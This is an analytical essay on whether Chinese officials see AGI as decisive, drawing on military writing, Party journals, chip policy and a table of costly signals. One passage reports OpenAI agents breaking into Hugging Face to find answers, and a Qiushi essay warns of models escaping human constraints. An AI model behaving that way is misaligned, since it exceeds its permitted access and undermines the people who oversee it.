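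Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *China's Embodied AI* that China has a broader idea than the West of how to reach AGI, and sees robots, drones and vehicles that interact with the physical world as an important route. If they are right, some of the factory automation that sceptics count as mere application is also AGI research, though an official can fund robots without having any opinion on AGI. According to American Affairs, a US policy journal, this idea has indeed reached the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, but the comparison of AI with electricity is perhaps more influential.

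In the August 2026 report that caused the row over bombing data centres, Jacob Stokes of CNAS considered four interpretations of what China is doing about AGI. He concluded that the truth was probably a "messy and still-developing mix" of them. He thought AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not "the North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. His conclusion fits the documents better than Chan's view or Johnson's, because city governments, ministries and laboratories don't all mean the same thing by AGI.

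### Racing and believing are different

Chan also proposes three signs that would show Beijing was sprinting towards AGI. It would import as many Nvidia H200 chips as it could, take over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and pool them, and stop companies from publishing their best models.

The first sign was still missing in November 2026, when Beijing was leaving H200s stuck in Hong Kong. Chan saw no evidence of the second in February. It is less clear whether the third has appeared. In July, Reuters reported (as quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*) that Chinese regulators were considering restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Laboratory leaders at that month's Shanghai conference said the government was not pressing them to close their models, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) suggested that the consensus for openness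 might be less durable than they believed.

Even a ban would be hard to interpret. Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model in ChinaTalk's title, had worried governments because it could break into computers. Regulators could want to keep a similar Chinese model out of foreign hands for the same reason, without considering AGI.

These signs show whether Beijing is racing, not whether it thinks AGI would be decisive. A government short of chips might believe AGI would be decisive and still conclude that it couldn't win a short race. It might even refuse American chips to avoid depending on a rival's supplies in such an important contest. But that reasoning makes sense only if the contest is long. Officials who expected AGI to decide everything within two or three years would surely have let the H200s in and worried about dependence later. The chips in Hong Kong are therefore good evidence that Beijing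 didn't expect a decisive AGI soon, but weaker evidence of what it expects in the 2030s.

### What two military scholars wrote

On 21 January 2025, the day Trump announced Stargate, *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, published an article headlined AGI带来的战争思考 ("Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI"). Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who wrote it, work at China's National Defense University, which trains senior commanders. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the army's first large computer wargaming system. The intended sense of "AGI" is clear, because they write it in Latin letters after the Chinese term, and an editor's note describes it as intelligence on a par with that of humans.

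Rong and Hu think AGI would not only improve existing weapons but also be disruptive by speeding up science and technology. In war, they expect it to favour the attacker so strongly that striking first becomes the best defence, which would make each side more afraid of the other. They think a much weaker country might have no chance to act. They also ask whether simulations could one day settle a war before anyone fights it. They end by telling readers to prioritise learning to work with AGI and guarding against a surprise attack by an adversary that has it.

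Few articles in official Chinese outlets come closer than Rong and Hu's to describing AGI as decisive. But they also think AGI weapons would spread more easily than nuclear ones, partly because they would be easier to use. If small countries could soon obtain the technology, it would be hard for any country to keep a permanent lead. Rong and Hu doubt that AGI would be the "ultimate deterrent", since its full effect would depend on letting machines decide when to fire. They also warn that armies with no experience of AGI could easily overestimate what a rival's system can do. They don't name the United States as the adversary.

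An editor wrote in a sceptical afterword that whenever people think they have come 90 per cent of the way to general-purpose AI, they find they have barely passed 10 per cent. The article appeared on page 7, in a forum for military debate. Editors presumably found it politically acceptable, but publication there doesn't make it doctrine.

The article had no visible follow-up. Chinese military writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models and buying equipment. The armed forces may have lost interest in AGI, or they may have moved the discussion into classified publications. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who found little evidence of a Chinese AGI programme run from the top, acknowledged that he could not see into the defence sector. This is the largest gap in the sceptics' case, because a belief in decisive AGI would matter most in the armed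 forces.

### The fear of losing control

Civilian writers worry more about machines that nobody controls. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who heads a safety institute in Beijing, discussed superintelligence with the *People's Daily* commentator Peng Fei in an interview the newspaper published on 9 January 2026, headlined 为何全球关注超级人工智能 ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"). China Daily published English excerpts in February as *Superintelligence development* (2026).

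Zeng separates AGI from superintelligence more sharply than most American writers. He describes AGI as a tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has broad uses. Superintelligence, in his account, would be more like a living thing, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people might not understand. Small differences between its goals and human values could lead to catastrophe. Zeng doubts that today's method of training AI on human feedback would work on such a system, and hopes that it could develop empathy and a moral sense. He thinks it is "better to slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety.

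*People's Daily* thus published a scientist's call for caution eight months before Amodei called for a slowdown and *Global Times* attacked Amodei. Zeng said that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development and that AI must not become an arms race, but he did not tie caution to an American lead. He said that one country might build the first superintelligence alone but could not make it safe alone. On this view, the country that builds it first may just be the first to lose control of it. According to Guancha, Zeng said at the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI.

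The interview shows only that the newspaper's editors thought Zeng's views were worth printing. In June 2026 *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a Party theory journal connected with *Qiushi*, printed nearly the opposite view in an article by Yang Jianlei, carried on *Qiushi*'s website. Yang called AI a tool of production, not a mysterious "digital life" or an all-powerful black box, and warned that panic about machines replacing people and blind worship of algorithms could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yang also admitted that China still depends on others for high-end training chips and is more used to following than leading. Someone who believed AGI would be decisive would find this alarming, but Yang concluded that China's factories and electricity would let it find its own path.

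In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, *Qiushi*'s website published a darker article under the name Zhong Yan (钟言). Zhong compared the agents to a student who climbs out of the exam hall to search the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong wrote that more and more people consider loss of control a real risk, and blamed the incident on America's market-led policy and lack of attention to safety. Zhong called for faster governance, not a halt to development. The fear in such a piece is hard to separate from the criticism of America.

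Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is more concerned about AI's effects inside China. In the essay he published on 13 September, he warned that AI could threaten the Party's hold on power and the country's political stability, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026). *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, described Beijing's "more immediate nightmare" as people using AI to tear society apart. Chen also complained about countries that use their AI advantages to hold others back, apparently meaning the United States. But he did not dwell on the prospect of an irreversible American lead, as a security minister might be expected to do if he were convinced one was imminent.

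### An "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* published 如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战 ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the by-line Qing Yuan (青原). In a sentence that attracted attention abroad, Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), and that this could even threaten human survival.

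In English, an intelligence explosion usually means that AI repeatedly builds better AI until it far exceeds human ability. The Chinese phrase is less precise, and the AI safety writer jacquesthibs (2026) says in *Trump on superintelligence* that some Chinese readers took it as a looser "intelligence burst". The context favours the stronger meaning. A paragraph earlier, Qing Yuan says that advanced agents already show signs of continually evolving by themselves, and that traditional tests can't predict the limits of their abilities. The idea was also no longer unusual in China, where the company Zhipu was saying it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

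The sentence comes at the end of a paragraph about risks that cross borders. The paragraph first lists faked recordings of politicians, AI-driven attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict by mistake. After the warning about human survival, Qing Yuan concludes that no country can manage such risks alone. The warning is thus part of an argument for global governance, a position Beijing has held for years.

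In a separate part of the essay, Qing Yuan criticizes the United States indirectly, accusing "certain countries" (个别国家) of overstretching national security and turning AI into a tool. Qing Yuan writes that these countries have repeatedly imposed unilateral export controls, split the global supply chain, and formed exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. In Qing Yuan's view, this widens the gap between rich and poor countries and erodes trust between the major powers, which holds up work on military AI and joint risk assessment. Qing Yuan names America, alongside Europe, in a passage about individual rights, so the vagueness about export controls looks deliberate.

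Qing Yuan never connects the two passages. If an intelligence explosion is possible, it would matter a great deal which country's laboratory set it off, and a suspicious reader could interpret the chip controls as an attempt to make sure it was an American one. Qing Yuan instead warns of a machine that no country controls, and criticizes America on the usual grounds of hegemony and exclusion.

The essay also doesn't use 通用人工智能 or a word for superintelligence, and it doesn't mention a race to either. Qing Yuan calls for safety red lines without saying where to draw them, wants to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and doesn't ask anyone to slow down. The most concrete proposal is to begin cooperation with low-sensitivity subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. This choice suggests that Qing Yuan doesn't think human extinction is a near prospect.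 Qing Yuan's reason for starting there is that the major powers trust one another too little for a broader agreement in the short term, which is probably true.

Readers disagree about how much authority the essay has. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs notes that others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. Readers usually judge a *Qiushi* article by its author's post or institution, but this byline gives neither. The essay's appearance in the printed journal supports Sheehan's view, as does the fact that much of the rest of the essay closely follows Xi's speech in July.

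The sentence about human survival goes further than that speech, in which Xi asked for AI that "always remains under human control", as quoted by ChinaTalk. The official news agency's commentary on the speech described various risks and called for AI to stay safe and controllable, but didn't mention an intelligence explosion. Three days after the *Qiushi* essay appeared, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and, in the Chinese record, again spoke only of human control. So the stronger wording was acceptable in the Party's main theoretical journal, but Xi had not adopted it. If leaders or ministries begin to repeat it, Sheehan's reading will look much more convincing.

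### What public texts can prove

If Chinese officials believe AGI would be decisive, they have reasons to understate it. Admitting it would concede that China is behind in the contest that matters most, and would help Americans who want to race. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate similarly dismisses as diplomatic rhetoric Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's statement that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". Chan replies that a government hiding its ambitions would also stop company founders from talking about AGI, which they do constantly. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has even described a path to self-improving superintelligence. Chan's reply is a good argument against the theory of a secret race, but a weaker one about officials' private beliefs, since few foreigners assume that a company's sales talk reflects the Politburo's views.

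Beijing also has reasons to exaggerate its fear of losing control of AI, because that fear supports its case for global rules and makes American policy look reckless. The warnings in *Qiushi* may therefore overstate how much officials worry about losing control, and officials' silence about a decisive American lead may hide worry about that, but outsiders cannot measure either effect.

Self-censorship adds to the problem, because Chinese experts rarely contradict settled policy. Yang's article in June and Qing Yuan's in November differ, which suggests that the leadership had not settled this question, at least in public. Each article is therefore more likely to reflect its author's own opinion and less likely to reflect what the leaders think.

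Outsiders with far better access have been wrong about China. *China’s Thickening Information Fog* (2024) quotes the journalist Edgar Snow, whom Mao favoured, as writing in 1962 that the gaps in outside knowledge of the country "seem limitless". American intelligence agencies did not do much better.

Actions that cost something are more informative than statements, though none of them would be conclusive.

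| Area | Would suggest sincere fear of decisive AGI | Would count against it | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Importing every good chip on offer | Limits that protect domestic suppliers | Limits in place |
| Computing power | Pooling companies' data centres for a few laboratories | Many separate projects | No known pooling |
| Open models | Closing the best models to protect a strategic lead | Continued publication | Restrictions reportedly considered in July |
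| Talks with Washington | Offering inspections in return for limits on AGI research | Proposing only low-sensitivity projects | An incident channel and general words on human control |
| Leaders' language | Repeated statements that the first to reach AGI wins for good | Comparisons with electricity or the internet | No known statement of this kind |
| Armed forces | Preparing for a surprise attack by a rival's AGI | Using AI only to improve existing weapons | One article in 2025, little visible since |

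An offer to accept inspections would be especially revealing, because Beijing values secrecy highly and would have little reason to give it up unless it feared either the technology or an American lead. Outsiders could try to tell which by looking at what Beijing asked for in return. If it feared losing control of AI, it would want safety rules for every laboratory, including its own, whereas a government afraid of a decisive American advantage would care most about stopping the leading laboratory. In the second case, it would probably accept limits on China only if they froze or narrowed the gap.

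Evidence up to November 2026 suggests that Chinese officials were taking the risk of losing control of AI more seriously than before, but few if any had shown publicly that they expected AGI to make an American lead permanent. If some do expect this, they are most likely to be in the armed forces, which have a duty to plan for a rival's decisive weapon even if they think it improbable, and which publish very little of what they plan.
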